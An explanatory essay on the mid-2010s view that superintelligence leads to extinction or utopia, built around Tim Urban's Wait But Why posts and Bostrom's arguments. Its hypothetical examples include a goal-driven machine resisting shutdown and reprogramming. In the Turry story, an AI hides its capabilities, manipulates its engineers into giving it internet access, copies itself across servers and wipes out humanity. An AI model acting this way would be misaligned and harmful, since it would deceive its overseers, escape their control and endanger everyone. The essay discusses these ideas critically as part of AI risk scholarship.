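# Superintelligence as Extinction or Utopia in Popular Writing of the Mid-2010s

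## What is superintelligence, and what does the extinction-or-utopia view claim?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform any human in nearly every field. People have argued for decades about what would happen if someone built it. One position, the extinction-or-utopia view, is that superintelligence will lead either to human extinction or to a vastly better, lasting future, with little in between. In January 2015, Tim Urban brought this view to a mass audience in two long posts on his blog, Wait But Why, titled "The Road to Superintelligence" and "Our Immortality or Extinction".

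Urban wrote as an interested outsider. The start-up investor Y Combinator (2018) introduced him on its podcast as a writer of long explainers who had co-founded the blog with Andrew Finn in 2013, and Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school journal, noted its stick-figure drawings. Most of the ideas in the posts came from other people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had just published *Superintelligence*. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist working at Google, was the leading optimist. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a merger with machines that multiplies human intelligence a billionfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had spent more than a decade warning that a superintelligence could be lethal.

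Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit whose main work in the mid-2010s was mathematical research on making a superintelligent system safe. Luke Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI in early 2015, went through Urban's posts passage by passage with corrections in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works to steer AI and other powerful technologies away from catastrophe. A notice on its website, *Wait But Why* (Guan, 2015), recommended Urban's posts to lay readers.

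### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task, like a chess program that can beat the world champion but can't play any other game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be about as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks, so one system could keep a firm's accounts, learn Portuguese and plan a house move. Superintelligence, which Urban shortens to ASI, would be far better than any human in nearly every field, including mathematics and negotiation. This definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Urban's first post, which Gizmodo republished, uses the term for anything from a computer a little smarter than a person to one trillions of times smarter, so an argument about the top of that range may not hold near the bottom.

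Writing about superintelligence uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense that leaves out wisdom and kindness. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that people tend to associate intelligence with good traits such as honesty, and they suggest the term "optimization power" instead, meaning the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments.

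An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, with each gain making the next one faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) quotes. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

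Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his three speeds: a slow takeoff takes decades or longer, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. A fast takeoff would be a machine that matched an average office worker on Monday and outthought every scientist alive by Wednesday. By contrast the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two language models that OpenAI released three years apart, as its example of gradual improvement. Bostrom models the process with a fraction:

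$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* (optimization power) is the effort going into improving it, and *R* (recalcitrance) is how hard it is to improve. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so *O* grows along with *I*. If *R* then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, so there is no explosion.

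The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a numerical example of the fast case in his *Superintelligence FAQ* of 2016. He imagines an AI that begins by making forty breakthroughs a year, each of which speeds up its work by 10%. The first takes about nine days and the second about eight. If the pattern held, the infinite series would fit into roughly a hundred days, so some physical limit would have to halt it before then. The example assumes that every breakthrough brings the same 10% gain, and nobody knows whether real breakthroughs would.

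In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt civilisation. Bostrom complains that most discussion of existential risk has dealt only with extinction.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example of failure, a machine with the final goal of minimising human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, because without humans there is no human suffering. MIRI's older term was "Friendly AI", which Urban uses. Muehlhauser explained that MIRI was dropping it because it made people think of C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*.

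### AI in January 2015

When Urban wrote, all the AI that people used was narrow. His examples included spam filters, Siri, Google Translate and programs that played chess and Scrabble. He also called it "spectacularly difficult" to build a computer that could look at a dog and tell whether it was a dog or a cat. That claim was already out of date, because neural networks had been improving fast at labelling photographs since 2012 and could tell the two animals apart.

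Language was the harder problem. Siri could answer simple questions and carry out commands, but no chatbot could hold a sensible conversation on whatever subject a user chose. Bostrom reported a common opinion that getting a machine to understand language as well as an adult does would be about as hard as building AGI. Muehlhauser thought machines would translate worse than an average human translator for at least another ten years.

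Of all board games, Go took computers the longest to master. In his book, Bostrom rated the best programs of 2012 as very strong amateurs and guessed that, at their current rate of improvement, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. As late as September 2015, according to Alexander, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

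As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can converse on almost any subject, describe photographs, translate, write software and prove new theorems, so the leading systems are no longer "narrow". More than a billion people use AI.

### Two ideas underneath the view

Much of the case for expecting a very intelligent machine to be dangerous, even if its makers meant well, rests on two ideas. Bostrom (2012) gave them their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*.

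The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have an enormous amount of that skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This is hard to picture because every highly intelligent being anyone has met was a person. Bostrom argues that human minds form a small cluster within the space of possible minds, so the fact that clever people get bored counting sand is poor evidence about machines.

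Bostrom can answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it without denying that moral facts exist. He defines intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and a system might have that skill while lacking whatever further faculty grasps moral truth. The thesis is hard to refute and also rather modest, since it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Armstrong, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Orthogonality leaves open how likely an actual laboratory is to build a sand-counter. Bostrom also notes that the thesis does not imply that designers could easily install whatever goal they liked.

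Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals give reasons to take the same intermediate steps. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone switching it off. It will also calculate more if it still has the same goal, so it has a reason to resist reprogramming. Better algorithms and more hardware would help too, and hardware takes matter and energy. A machine making paperclips would have the same reasons, and neither machine has to value survival or wealth for its own sake.

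Giving a superintelligent machine a small goal might not make it safe. Bostrom describes a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. It could go on checking the count forever, since each check makes it slightly more certain and uses up nothing that matters to its goal. In this account, humans matter to such machines as possible threats and as physical material. A machine built to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years while that produced more digits, then turn on them once it calculated that it could produce more without them.

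Popular retellings tend to omit the limits of Bostrom's version. He claims that *many* agents would have these reasons in a *wide range* of situations, not that all agents always would. His case for unlimited expansion concerns a singleton, a single decision-making power with no rival able to stop it. He concedes that the strategic considerations among competitors of similar strength are complicated and poorly understood. The argument also applies only to systems that pursue goals, and Muehlhauser pointed out that most AI programs of 2015 did not. Siri, for example, worked from a long list of rules about what to output when, as far as he could tell.

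### Three claims in one

Urban pictures humanity wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other. In his picture, superintelligence is likely to knock humanity off the beam, and nobody can get back on. The image combines three claims that could be true or false separately.

1. Outcomes will be extreme. Superintelligence will affect humanity far more than ordinary technologies do, with a serious chance of extinction and a serious chance of utopia.
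2. Few outcomes lie between the extremes.
3. Whichever outcome comes is permanent.

The first two claims sound almost the same. To see the difference, suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, each divide 100% probability among five possible results of building a superintelligence. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | 15% |
| Survival in a much worse world | 7% | 20% |
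| A world about as good as today's | 6% | 30% |
| A much better world with serious faults | 7% | 20% |
| Utopia | 40% | 15% |

Ann's forecast is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks with a dip between them, while Ben's has a single peak in the middle. Both accept the first claim, because no responsible regulator would license a bridge or a medicine that carried a 15% chance of extinction. Only Ann accepts the second, since she puts 80% on the two extremes and Ben puts 30% there.

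On Ann's numbers, almost everything depends on whether humanity reaches extinction or utopia, so it makes sense to put nearly all effort into influencing that. Ben has as much reason as anyone to fear extinction, but he also puts 70% on worlds where people survive and their lives could go better or worse, so he will care about how power and wealth are shared in them. Comparing averages would miss this difference, because both forecasts average zero when outcomes are scored from −2 to +2. The second claim also doesn't require the two extremes to be equally likely. Someone who gave extinction 85% and utopia 10% would hold it as firmly as Ann does.

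The third claim is that either outcome would be permanent. Urban calls each one an attractor state, a term he takes from Bostrom for a condition that a system tends to fall into and then stays in. Taken literally, the claim is too strong for both outcomes. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is going extinct *early*. "Permanent" therefore has to mean something like "for as long as physics allows".

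Permanence is also independent of the second claim, as Bostrom's own classification of existential catastrophes shows. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Both outcomes are permanent, though neither is extinction or utopia. In subsequent ruination, the opposite case, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

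Extinction would last, since no species has come back from it. A utopia would need something to sustain it, perhaps a singleton able to prevent every later war, accident or bad decision. The claims that such a power would arise and that it would stay benevolent are further predictions that need supporting arguments.

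## What did Wait But Why's two posts of 2015 say?

Urban (2015) opens *The AI Revolution* with a note on why the first post took him three weeks. He had started reading about AI, could hardly believe what he read, and decided it was "by far THE most important topic for our future". In Part 1, "The Road to Superintelligence", he tries to persuade readers who think of AI as science fiction that a machine far cleverer than anyone alive could exist within a few decades. In Part 2, "Our Immortality or Extinction", he considers what such a machine would do to humanity.

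### Part 1: from a time machine to a god

The argument begins with a man from 1750 whom Urban brings to 2015. After seeing cars, the internet and the International Space Station, the man might die of shock. If he then went home and fetched someone from 1500, his guest would marvel at the maps and the physics but survive. To kill a guest, he would need one from about 12,000 BC, before farming. A host from that time would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban calls the gap needed to kill someone a "Die Progress Unit". This gap has shrunk from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred, and he thinks the next one might be only a couple of decades.

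The numbers in this series are Urban's guesses, since nobody can measure how shocked a hunter-gatherer would be. They illustrate Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the claim that advanced societies progress faster because they are more advanced. Kurzweil reckoned that the years from 2000 to 2014 held as much progress as the whole twentieth century, and that the twenty-first century will hold a thousand times as much as the twentieth. The post gives no unit for checking this, and Muehlhauser told readers that acceleration outside information technology is heavily debated.

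Urban expects his reader to answer "nahhhhh", and he gives three reasons to distrust that reaction. People extend the past in a straight line when they should expect exponential growth. Recent history misleads them, because progress comes in S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off. And personal experience makes them "stubborn old men about the future". Urban concedes that 2008 to 2015 had been less groundbreaking than the years before, but a lull can be the flat part of an S-curve, so neither fast nor slow progress would count against his theory.

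He then sorts AI into narrow, general and superintelligent kinds. He says narrow AI can do limited damage, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, when a trading program reacted to an unexpected situation and briefly wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market. He is more concerned with what narrow AI leads to, and calls each new narrow system another brick in the road to AGI.

AGI needs hardware and software. For hardware, Gizmodo's copy of the post gives Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer could already do 34 quadrillion, but it cost $390 million and drew 24 megawatts, against the brain's 20 watts. Urban asks when $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing. By his figures, it bought a trillionth of that in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, which points to a whole brain's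 worth in 2025. He presents this as Moore's law, which he states as a doubling about every two years, but his figures require a doubling every year. Doubling every two years multiplies computing power by 32 in a decade, while his figures need a factor of a thousand. At the slower rate, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2035.

On software, Urban admits that "no one really knows how to make it smart". He describes three strategies. Engineers could copy the brain, either by borrowing its design, as artificial neural networks do, or by scanning a real one slice by slice and running it as a program. They could imitate evolution by breeding the programs that do best at certain tasks. Or they could build a computer whose main job is AI research and let it improve itself, which he thinks may be the most promising method. He calls the strategies far-fetched but says one of them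 will eventually work. His only argument for this is that evolution once produced a brain.

Urban argued that AGI would not stay at human level for long. Microprocessors already ran about ten million times faster than neurons, and computers could share whatever one of them learned. He also thought human intelligence covers a narrower range than people suppose, so a machine that had surpassed the animals would at first seem like "a dumb human" and almost immediately afterwards be smarter than Einstein.

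Part 1 ends with the fastest version of that climb, which Urban introduces with "this could happen". After decades of work, a computer understands the world as well as a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes later it is superintelligent, "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban gives no source for the 170,000 and doesn't explain what such a multiple of intelligence would mean. Muehlhauser objected that learning often requires waiting for slow physical processes.

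Urban then quickly concludes that such a machine would be omnipotent. He reasons that because human brains invented wifi, something vastly smarter "should have no problem" positioning every atom in the world as it likes. It could end ageing and disease, or all life. Urban calls it a god and closes by asking whether it will be a nice one. Because he assumes a single machine with unlimited power, his question already tends towards two answers, utopia or extinction.

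### Part 2: the staircase, the beam and the tripwire

The second Wait But Why post starts by distinguishing thinking faster from thinking better. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't assemble an intricate model with a set of tools. It couldn't even grasp that people built a skyscraper, because to a chimp anything that big is part of nature. Urban draws intelligence as a staircase with animals on the steps. A machine only two steps above humans would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimps, and couldn't explain its work to people even if it tried. An intelligence explosion might put a machine far above the top of the staircase he drew. In a footnote, Urban says he placed the animals by rough guess, without numerical data.

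Urban concludes that "there is no way to know what ASI will do", and that anyone who pretends otherwise doesn't understand what superintelligence means. A few paragraphs later he reports Bostrom's belief that every possible outcome falls into one of two broad categories. These views are compatible, since a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict losing to him. That prediction depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win, though, and Urban hasn't yet said what a superintelligence would want. At this point he is relying on Bostrom's authority, and he acknowledges that his conclusions hold only if Bostrom and others are right, though from his reading "it seems like they really might be".

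The two sides of the balance beam stand for Bostrom's two categories. Urban estimates that 99.9% of all species have fallen off on the extinction side, and none has yet been intelligent enough to fall off the other. He also describes a tripwire that evolution may be moving toward, slowly raising intelligence until some species can build a superintelligence, which would set off an explosion that decides the future of all living things.

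Urban then asks when superintelligence will arrive and whether it will lead to extinction or utopia. He estimates 2060 for the first, based on expert surveys and his own guess. For the second, he draws a map of opinion.

### What the middle of the map means

The map places experts by when they expect superintelligence and how good or bad they expect it to be. Kurzweil and other optimists are on "Confident Corner". Yudkowsky is among those on "Anxious Avenue", near the middle. "Panicked Prairie" and "Hopeless Hills" are at the far left, the pessimistic end. Urban says that over three quarters of the experts he came across belonged on Confident Corner or Anxious Avenue, but he publishes no list, so readers can't tell whom he counted.

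Urban explains that people in the middle of the chart, on Anxious Avenue, find both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcomes plausible and aren't sure which will happen. Those who expect superintelligence to make little difference are in a separate, neutral camp. Without this explanation, readers could think that people on Anxious Avenue expect a middling future. Muehlhauser thought many of the people Urban had in mind were much more pessimistic than their place on the chart suggested.

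The map also includes a camp for the reader, the "I Like to Think About Other Things Camp". Urban says that one goal of the posts is to get people out of it and into one of the expert camps, even if they end up totally uncertain, at the exact centre of the chart.

### The utopian half

Urban describes the good outcome first and asks readers to set aside their scepticism while he does. He introduces Kurzweil at length, covering his inventions (among them the first flatbed scanner), his bestselling books and his job at Google. He says he does this because Kurzweil's predictions make him sound like "a crackpot" and readers need to know that he isn't one.

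Kurzweil forecasts that three simultaneous revolutions, in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, will bring about the singularity in 2045. Urban explains nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres, by imagining a giant tall enough to reach the space station who has to build delicate objects from parts ranging in size from a grain of sand to an eyeball. If engineers could go further and place individual atoms, an object's cost would depend on how complex its structure was, and a diamond might be cheaper than a pencil eraser.

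Urban describes an apocalypse even in this section, in which self-replicating robots run out of control and feed on carbon. If they doubled every 100 seconds, 130 doublings would consume all life on Earth in about three and a half hours. He then reports that Eric Drexler, the engineer who named this scenario "gray goo", said in an email that it belongs with zombie stories.

With tools like these, a superintelligence could stop carbon emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could turn rubbish into real meat or a giant cube of apple, and bring back extinct species. Disputes over economics and ethics would be "painfully obvious" to it. Urban says one benefit, an end to ageing, changed everything he thought he knew. He reasons that a body is a physical object that wears out like a car, and that a car would run forever if someone kept replacing its parts perfectly. Tiny robots in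 the blood could repair cells. A 60-year-old could walk into an "age refresher" and come out with the body of a 30-year-old, and a 90-year-old with dementia could come out ready to start a new career. Kurzweil goes further and expects people to replace their organs, then their blood, and eventually everything biological, until humans and AI have merged.

The post first uses "immortality" to describe a species that never dies out, in the balance beam metaphor, and later a person who never grows old, in the passage on the age refresher. A species can last forever while each of its members dies at eighty, and a generation of ageless people could still die in a war. The post treats the two as one prize, which makes the good side of the beam far more attractive to readers who want to be alive to enjoy it.

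Urban reports that critics have mocked Kurzweil's vision as "the rapture of the nerds", and he guesses that for every expert who fervently agrees with Kurzweil, three think he is way off. Urban had expected critics to call the vision impossible, and he was impressed that most instead told him, in effect, that it could all happen if humanity reached superintelligence safely, but that doing so safely was the hard part. Muehlhauser replied that most AI scientists probably would call it impossible. Kurzweil himself answers worries about the danger by arguing that AI will develop inside human bodies and institutions and so will share human values, "because it will be us". Urban found that about 20 of the more than 700 pages in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* discuss the dangers.

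### Turry

The case for the bad outcome rests largely on a story about Robotica, a fictional start-up of fifteen people. Robotica builds an AI called Turry, whose mechanical arm writes "We love our customers. ~Robotica" on card after card, and hopes to sell it to companies that send marketing mail. Turry photographs each card, compares it with thousands of handwriting samples and gets a rating of good or bad. Its only goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving. Nobody in the story means any harm, and its first lesson is that a disaster doesn't need an evil inventor or an evil machine.

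Turry improves quickly and also gets better at improving. It devises an algorithm that lets it scan its samples three times faster. This is the start of an intelligence explosion, but the engineers just see a good product. They have given Turry speech and some books, and they enjoy talking to it.

One day the team asks Turry what would help with its work, and it asks for a large library of casual English, including slang. The easy way to provide this is to connect Turry to the internet, but company rules forbid that for any AI that teaches itself. Because competitors are close behind and Turry still seems well below human level, the team connects it for an hour. On a first reading, this shows how commercial competition can lead people to break a safety rule. Urban later reveals that Turry was already superintelligent and was hiding it, and that it chose its request by predicting how the team's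 discussion would go. The episode therefore also illustrates that a machine might behave well only because it is still too weak to do otherwise, and that people can't safely confine something that understands them better than they understand themselves.

A month later the engineers start coughing. Everyone in the office is dead within five minutes, and by the end of the day humans are extinct. During its hour online, Turry had copied its code to other servers and tricked hundreds of people into small errands, such as delivering DNA to laboratories, that led to self-replicating nanobots. The nanobots spread across the planet and released poison gas all at once. The story illustrates instrumental convergence. People could have switched Turry off or changed its goal, and their bodies were a convenient source of atoms, so killing them helped it write notes. Urban compares this to getting a haircut,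 which people do without hating their hair.

In the last part of the story, Turry dismantles much of the Earth to make paper, pens, solar panels and more Turrys. It covers what is left with mile-high stacks of the same friendly note and sends out probes to start doing the same on other planets. The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis, because Turry's original goal stays the same even after it becomes more intelligent than anyone can imagine.

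Urban tells the story twice, first as the engineers experience it and then with Turry's plan filled in, which makes the ending feel inevitable. But he made it inevitable by deciding that the takeoff would go unnoticed, that a plan of thousands of parts would run for a month "without a hitch", and that no other advanced AI would get in the way. The story is a good explanation of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, but it gives no evidence of how likely that outcome is.

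It also conflicts with one of Urban's best points, a warning against imagining machines as people. He says that a spider made far smarter than any human would not become kind or funny, because it would still be a spider, and that a computer has even less in common with people than a spider does. Yet he calls Turry "she" throughout and writes that she "played dumb, and she played nice". In a later talk, which Knowledge at Wharton reported, he replaced Turry with the better-known machine that makes paper clips and said that in 300 years the whole galaxy would be paper clips. The machine would have to travel faster than light to do this, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

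After the story, Urban considers kinder goals for an AI than writing notes and argues that each goes wrong. If its makers tell it to make people happy, it may put electrodes in their brains and leave them as contented vegetables. If they tell it to keep people safe, it may imprison them at home. If they give it a fixed moral code, it will hold humanity to present-day ethics permanently, which in a thousand years would be as bad as being stuck with medieval ethics now. Humans survive in all three futures, but none is a utopia, and Urban never says where they belong on the beam.

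### Where Urban hedges, and where he stops

The posts contain more qualifications than their reputation suggests. Urban writes that who controls a superintelligence will decide whether it is unbelievably great, unfathomably terrible "or something in between". He includes a neutral camp on his map and reports that surveyed experts gave a roughly neutral outcome from AGI a 17% chance. He notes that "existential risk" technically covers a future in which everyone suffers permanently. Near the end, he makes his conclusion conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on its effects being as extreme and permanent as he thinks most experts expect.

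Urban also discusses what he calls the "Jafar Scenario", after the villain of *Aladdin* who gets hold of the genie. In it, a malicious person, group or government builds the first superintelligence and uses it for its own ends. Urban says this would definitely be bad, but he sets it aside because the experts he read thought that bad people would have as much trouble controlling the machine as good people, and so didn't see this as the scenario likely "to kill us all". That is a fair reason for ranking it low as a cause of extinction, but it doesn't apply to a tyrant who keeps control and leaves his subjects alive. Urban drops that possibility without giving an argument.

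Urban tends to drop the qualifications when he turns to what readers should do. He mentions mass unemployment and population growth from the end of ageing, but writes that "the only thing we should be obsessing over" is existential risk. In a footnote on jobs, he writes that most people seem to think that if humanity survives, wealth will surge and some system for sharing it will "inevitably" follow. Towards the end he compares the world to *Game of Thrones*, where the characters fight each other and ignore what is coming from north of the wall. Once humanity is off the beam, he says, its present problems will either all be easy to solve or won't exist, because "dead people don't have problems". This is the strongest statement of the extinction-or-utopia view in either post, and it omits the neutral 17%, Jafar and the people locked in their homes.

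Urban thinks the outcome depends on a race between AI development and safety research. Companies, governments and secret laboratories are all hurrying to build more capable systems, and most of the money goes into speed. The first superintelligence could suppress every later one and rule indefinitely as a singleton. Humanity is "in very good hands" if the people working on safety finish first, but otherwise something like Turry probably takes over. The best proposal Urban found for a safe goal was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had grown up further together. He is definitely not excited about everyone's fate depending on how a computer interprets that description, but he thinks enough smart people with enough foresight might find a way to make superintelligence safe.

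So he wants the world to take as long as it needs. He pictures the next million years of human lives looking back at the present and hoping that nobody messes it up. Then he thinks about not dying, and becomes less sure. Perhaps, he thinks, humanity's music and art aren't that good, and those future people aren't hoping for anything, because they don't exist. Caution might protect the species, but it could also delay the cure for ageing until after his death, and he admits it would be "a massive bummer" if someone found the cure right after he died. He says he had been flip-flopping like this for a month. He doesn't settle the question, and ends the post by asking readers to talk about the subject.

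## Where did the two outcomes come from, and what did the retelling change?

The central claim of the second Wait But Why post is that superintelligence could lead humanity to either extinction or utopia. Urban credits this idea to Bostrom but gives no source note for it, although he does give notes for a remark about vampires and a line of Yeats. The hope of utopia and the fear of extinction are both older than Bostrom's work, and for a long time mostly different people held them.

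### The last invention

I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper with the hopeful claim that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He went on to call it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, quotes this condition. Bostrom had replaced it with an ellipsis in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), but restored it when he quoted Good again in *Superintelligence*.

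When Good wrote "need", he meant that people could stop inventing because the machine would do it for them. Urban's version, "the last invention we'll ever make", could also describe a species about to die. James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* Urban recommends, found a note from 1998 in which Good himself suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from keeping the machines under control. He still accepted the feedback loop but doubted that its condition would be met. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who knew Good, told Khatchadourian that Good called a lot of his ideas "partly baked", and that people were now studying this one like a Bible.

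In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He was less definite about what would follow. He thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, since people might survive with the standing that animals have now. He also imagined a happy outcome in which people lived forever, but doubted whether ideas of good and evil formed by separate human minds would apply to it.

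Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In an essay for *Wired* in 2000, Joy accepted much of what Kurzweil expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He worried that their products could copy themselves, so that one robot could become a swarm, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near*, in 2005, that enforcing such a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and that the ban would drive the work underground. Urban's second post names Joy only as someone who, like Kurzweil, expects superintelligence soon, and lists his essay as further reading.

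### How the hope and the fear came together

Bostrom and Yudkowsky held both expectations, extinction and utopia, at once. In the 1990s both belonged to an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, whose members, as Khatchadourian describes them, wanted superintelligence because they hoped to use it to abolish disease and death. "My background is transhumanism," Bostrom told him, and he described its character as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". People who started there already believed in the benefits of superintelligence, but came to doubt whether humanity would survive to enjoy them.

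The history of the two outcomes explains a long quotation in Urban's post, in which Bostrom writes enthusiastically about an end to disease, poverty and ageing. Urban presents it as a concession from a man famous for his warnings. The passage appears to come from "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a short paper that Bostrom published in 2003, eleven years before *Superintelligence*. In it he recommended giving a superintelligence philanthropic goals, and he hoped it would arrive before advanced nanotechnology so that it could help people survive that too. The paper also describes a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Urban left out a third possibility in the paper, a false utopia that looks desirable now but in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost.

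Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect few outcomes between the two. In a 2008 book chapter, he treated AI as both a possible cause of human extinction and a possible defence against other causes. He also warned against predicting what a powerful machine will do from its abilities alone, without knowing its goals, which he called the giant cheesecake fallacy. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because it would also need a motive to bake them.

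In a 2009 blog post on the fragility of value, Yudkowsky argued that nearly right goals might be little better than wrong ones. A machine with every human value except the dislike of boredom, for example, might find the single best experience and replay it indefinitely. He allowed that not every omission would do so much damage, but he thought more than one would. If he was right, a near miss could fall far short of utopia without causing extinction, because someone might still be alive to have the repeated experience.

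### Bostrom's maps have more than two regions

Bostrom's general argument for extreme outcomes is in *The Future of Humanity*, and most of it would work without AI. Bostrom sorted the long-term possibilities into four families:

- **Extinction.** Humans die out and leave no successors.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilisation falls, people rebuild it, and it falls again, indefinitely.
- **Plateau.** Technology levels off, either near its present level or somewhat higher.
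- **Posthumanity.** Technology or wealth changes some basic condition of life radically.

He argued that collapse and plateau become less likely the further ahead one looks. Each cycle of collapse and rebuilding has some chance of being the last, because humanity might die out or reach posthumanity. If that chance is 2%, the pattern has only about a 13% chance of lasting a hundred cycles. It could go on forever only if the chance of ending shrank towards zero fast enough. The collapses would also need an oddly precise cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, however well prepared, but never strong enough to kill everybody.

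A permanent plateau needs something to stop technology for good. Physical law doesn't seem to forbid a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would have to block every route to it, so a failure of nanotechnology wouldn't be enough if biotechnology or AI still worked. People might decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. A government that enforced it with mind control or total surveillance might change human life so much that the result would itself count as posthuman. Even so, Bostrom thought the plateau slightly more likely to last than recurrent collapse, because a very stable regime with strong surveillance powers might keep things as they are.

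Bostrom did think that outcomes between the two extremes become less likely over time. But he was writing about centuries at least, and his argument grows stronger over millennia. He would still be right if civilisation spent the next 300 years on a plateau and then left it, even though a dozen generations would have lived their whole lives on that plateau.

Bostrom also defines his top category, posthuman civilisation, by capability rather than happiness. A civilisation qualifies if it meets any one of several conditions, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and near-complete control over what most people see and hear. A civilisation of more than a trillion miserable people would therefore qualify. Bostrom avoided the word "progress" because technology can expand without making life better. He also allowed that a posthuman civilisation might slip back,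 although he thought the yearly risk could fall.

Bostrom classified the bad outcomes separately. When he introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he divided them into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, which correspond roughly to extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination in his later work. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and a flawed one among the shrieks.

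Every possible future either is or isn't an existential catastrophe in this broad sense, so the two categories cover every case. They no longer do when "existential catastrophe" is narrowed to "extinction", because crunches, shrieks and whimpers then fit neither category. The second Wait But Why post narrows the term this way: "Typically, existential risk means extinction."

Bostrom's way of measuring value also leaves little room for outcomes between extinction and utopia. In one calculation that Khatchadourian reports, if there is even a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds across the cosmos, then cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. By this measure, a pleasant Earth that never grows beyond ten billion people looks like a failure. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later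 paper from the research group Forethought, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four". His conclusion applies to people who add up all well-being and have no aversion to gambles. For anyone who values things differently, the pleasant Earth may be a good outcome.

### The two attractors

Urban's beam is a good picture of the 2009 argument. Bostrom drew the human condition as a narrow band among all possible levels of development, and thought civilisation was less and less likely to stay inside it. The image may come from a talk Bostrom gave at Google, which Urban used as a source.

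The closest printed match for the two attractor states is a diagram in *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom captioned as showing "possible trajectories for a hypothetical wise singleton". By "wise" he meant patient and alert to existential risk. In the diagram, a singleton with too little capability soon dies out, while one above a certain threshold almost certainly keeps growing until it can colonise and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe. Bostrom called the two attractors extinction and astronomical capability.

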